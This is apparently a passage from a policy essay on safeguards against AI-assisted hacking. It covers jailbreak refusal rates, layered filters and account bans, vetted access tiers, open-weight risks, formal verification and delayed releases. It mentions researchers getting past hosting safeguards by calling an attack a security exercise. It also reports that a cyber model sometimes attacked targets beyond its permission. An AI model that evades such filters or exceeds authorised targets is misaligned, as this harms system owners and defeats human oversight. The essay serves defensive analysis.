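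Safeguards on a closed service work best against outsiders who use it. Astra's refusal rate on cyber jailbreak tests was 91.5%, up from 59% for Sol. Some of this large improvement may come from the choice of test. OpenAI notes in Astra's system card that attacker models wrote its fixed set of jailbreak prompts to defeat older models, so older models were bound to do badly on them. Half the prompts came from an attacker that OpenAI had not used in training, so they better test whether Astra merely learned to recognise familiar tricks.

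Refusal tests measure only one layer of defence against misuse. OpenAI also runs automatic classifiers that look for harmful use, reviews activity afterwards and checks for patterns across a user's conversations. It gives accounts that seem risky a model that refuses a wider range of requests.

These layers can be much more effective together than alone. If the model lets 8.5% of harmful requests through and a filter misses a tenth of those, a user's chance of at least one success in 20 attempts falls from 83% to 16%. If the company also closes the account after three attempts, the chance is under 3%. But a criminal can open new accounts, and these figures hold only if the model's mistakes are unrelated to the filter's. A request that looks like legitimate security work may get past both.

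Defenders are hard to tell apart from attackers because both look for the same flaws. When Ament and colleagues ran their Firefox experiments, they described the work as a security exercise, and none of the companies hosting GLM-5.3 stopped them. Apart from that description, they consider their actions indistinguishable from a real attack. Stricter filters would have caught them, but also many people trying to fix Firefox.

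### Vetted access for defenders

Developers have tried to avoid this problem by checking who the customer is. OpenAI's Daybreak programme has a Daybreak Blue tier for defensive work and a Daybreak Red tier for customers who test security by attacking systems with permission. Google gave its Gemini 4 Argon model to vetted defenders first, and Anthropic now has three tiers of access for security work.

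In November, OpenAI released GPT-6 Cyber, a version of Astra trained for authorised research into software flaws, to a small group of approved Daybreak Red customers. By default, these customers can send automated requests only from approved networks, so a stolen password alone may not be enough to use the model. OpenAI says GPT-6 Cyber beats Astra on most cyber tasks. Irregular found the two broadly comparable except on long operations, where GPT-6 Cyber did better. Riley reports that neither model got past fully hardened targets in OpenAI's own challenges.

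OpenAI also trained GPT-6 Cyber to stick to targets its user has permission to attack. In a test based on the Hugging Face incident, it went beyond those targets in 0.07% of runs, compared with 5.51% for its predecessor, and in none when OpenAI added safety instructions. This training is good protection against accidents, but it helps less against an approved customer who lies about having permission.

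Some security researchers think these restrictions do more harm than good. Saxe (2026), in *Restrictive AI cyber policy around both closed and open models*, points out that defenders outnumber attackers, have more computing power and can check software before they release it. Attackers are unlikely to rely on monitored closed models, and open-weight models are only a few months behind. Saxe therefore wants closed models' hacking abilities to be widely available, with monitoring and a quick response to abuse.

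Saxe's argument is convincing for the many defenders whom vetting leaves out, such as volunteers who maintain small but widely used programs. If 10,000 projects need checking and only 500 have access, the other 9,500 will still be unchecked when attackers get next year's open-weight model. But Saxe wrote in July that AI had not yet revolutionised attackers' operations, and evidence from October makes that claim harder to defend. Saxe also wants American companies to release more open-weight models. The argument is weaker here because it relies on monitoring as a safeguard, which those models would lack.

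Nathan Lambert, who writes about open models, had gone further and argued that the world would have been "more or less fine" if Mythos Preview's weights had leaked in April. He reconsidered this at the end of October in *Was I wrong about open models & cyber risks?* (Lambert, 2026). He largely stands by it, though nervously, and accepts that "fine" understates an expensive and turbulent period of adjustment. He still expects familiar problems to accelerate, not a new kind of disaster, because an attacker who has found a flaw must complete several other steps to do harm. The surge in attacks came about two months after GLM-5.3's release. This doesn't prove that open-weight models caused it, but the lack of visible harm in the first month was clearly too little evidence to draw conclusions from.

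By June, the cybersecurity agencies of the Five Eyes countries (the United States, Britain, Canada, Australia and New Zealand) were urging organisations to prepare. In *Open-Weight Model Advances Make the Mythos Debate Moot*, Uren (2026) interprets their warning to mean that nobody can now restrict strong hacking abilities to well-meaning users. If so, limits on access can give defenders more time but can't replace better defences.

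### Proving that software is safe

A machine-checked proof can show that a program has no flaws of a particular kind, which searching for flaws can't do. A programmer, or now an AI system, writes a mathematical argument that the program always has a certain property, and a small, trusted piece of software checks every step.

Such proofs used to take too much labour to be practical for most software. Verifying seL4, the core of an operating system, took 20 person-years. In October 2026, Anthropic and its partner Theorem announced that Claude had written machine-checked proofs of security properties for 123 open-source software libraries, in some cases after fixing flaws it found. Anthropic describes the work in *LLMs are making formal software verification feasible at a much larger scale*.

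In the model with 100 flaws, a proof moves defenders straight to 100% for the kind of flaw it covers. Even an AGI couldn't find a flaw that a correct proof rules out, because the flaw isn't there. Few other defences will keep their value once attackers have AGI.

A proof covers only what it states, though. One of Anthropic's examples shows that certain test programs built from a library for RISC-V chips can't crash with a memory error, provided they run a single sequence of instructions and the input is below a set size. The proof does not cover larger inputs, other kinds of error or an employee who gives away a password. The 123 libraries are also a tiny part of the world's software. Much of the rest is old, and its owners may not have a precise description of what it is supposed to do, which a proof requires.

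### Holding models back

Developers can also delay a release until safeguards improve, as OpenAI did with Astra. On 30 November 2026, Amodei announced in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* that Anthropic had paused general release of new frontier models until its misuse filters were better. The company had also delayed the main training of its next model by at least six weeks, to January, to improve security and alignment.

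Holding back a release keeps the model from customers who might get around its filters, while approved defenders could still use it. Postponing training delays the model's capabilities for everyone, including defenders. The AI Futures Project estimated in *Reacting to Dario's 'We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2'* that the training delay would delay dangerous capabilities by a median of only two to three days.

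Neither delay stops a rival that trains its own open-weight model. If Anthropic held a model back for four months and an equivalent open-weight model appeared after six, defenders would have six months in total, the same as without the delay. The delay would help more if rivals were training on the closed model's answers, known as distillation, because they would have to wait for access.

### Who these measures stop

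The measures differ most in whom they affect.

| Measure | Outsider using a service | User of open weights | Thief with the weights | Owner of the model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trained refusals | Usually stop a single request | Removable | Removable | Removable |
| Filters, monitoring and bans | Limit repeated attempts | Absent | Absent | The owner controls them |
| Vetted access | Keeps most criminals away from the strongest tools | No effect | No effect | No effect |
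| Delayed release | Works until the release | Little effect | No effect | No effect |
| Encryption and internal access controls | No effect | No effect | Make theft harder | May stop a single insider |
| Fixes and proofs | Protect the target | Protect the target | Protect the target | Protect the target |

Developers' reports about safeguards mostly concern the first column of the table. Even a refusal rate of 100% would leave the other three columns almost unchanged. Only the defence in the last row helps against everyone, and it works only when the attack depends on a software flaw, so it would not stop a president from replacing officials with loyal AI systems.

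If an AGI appeared under conditions like those of late 2026, large software companies with early access could probably fix many of the software flaws it found before an open-weight equivalent existed. Small organisations probably could not fix theirs in time, and preparations for a new pathogen would have barely begun by then.
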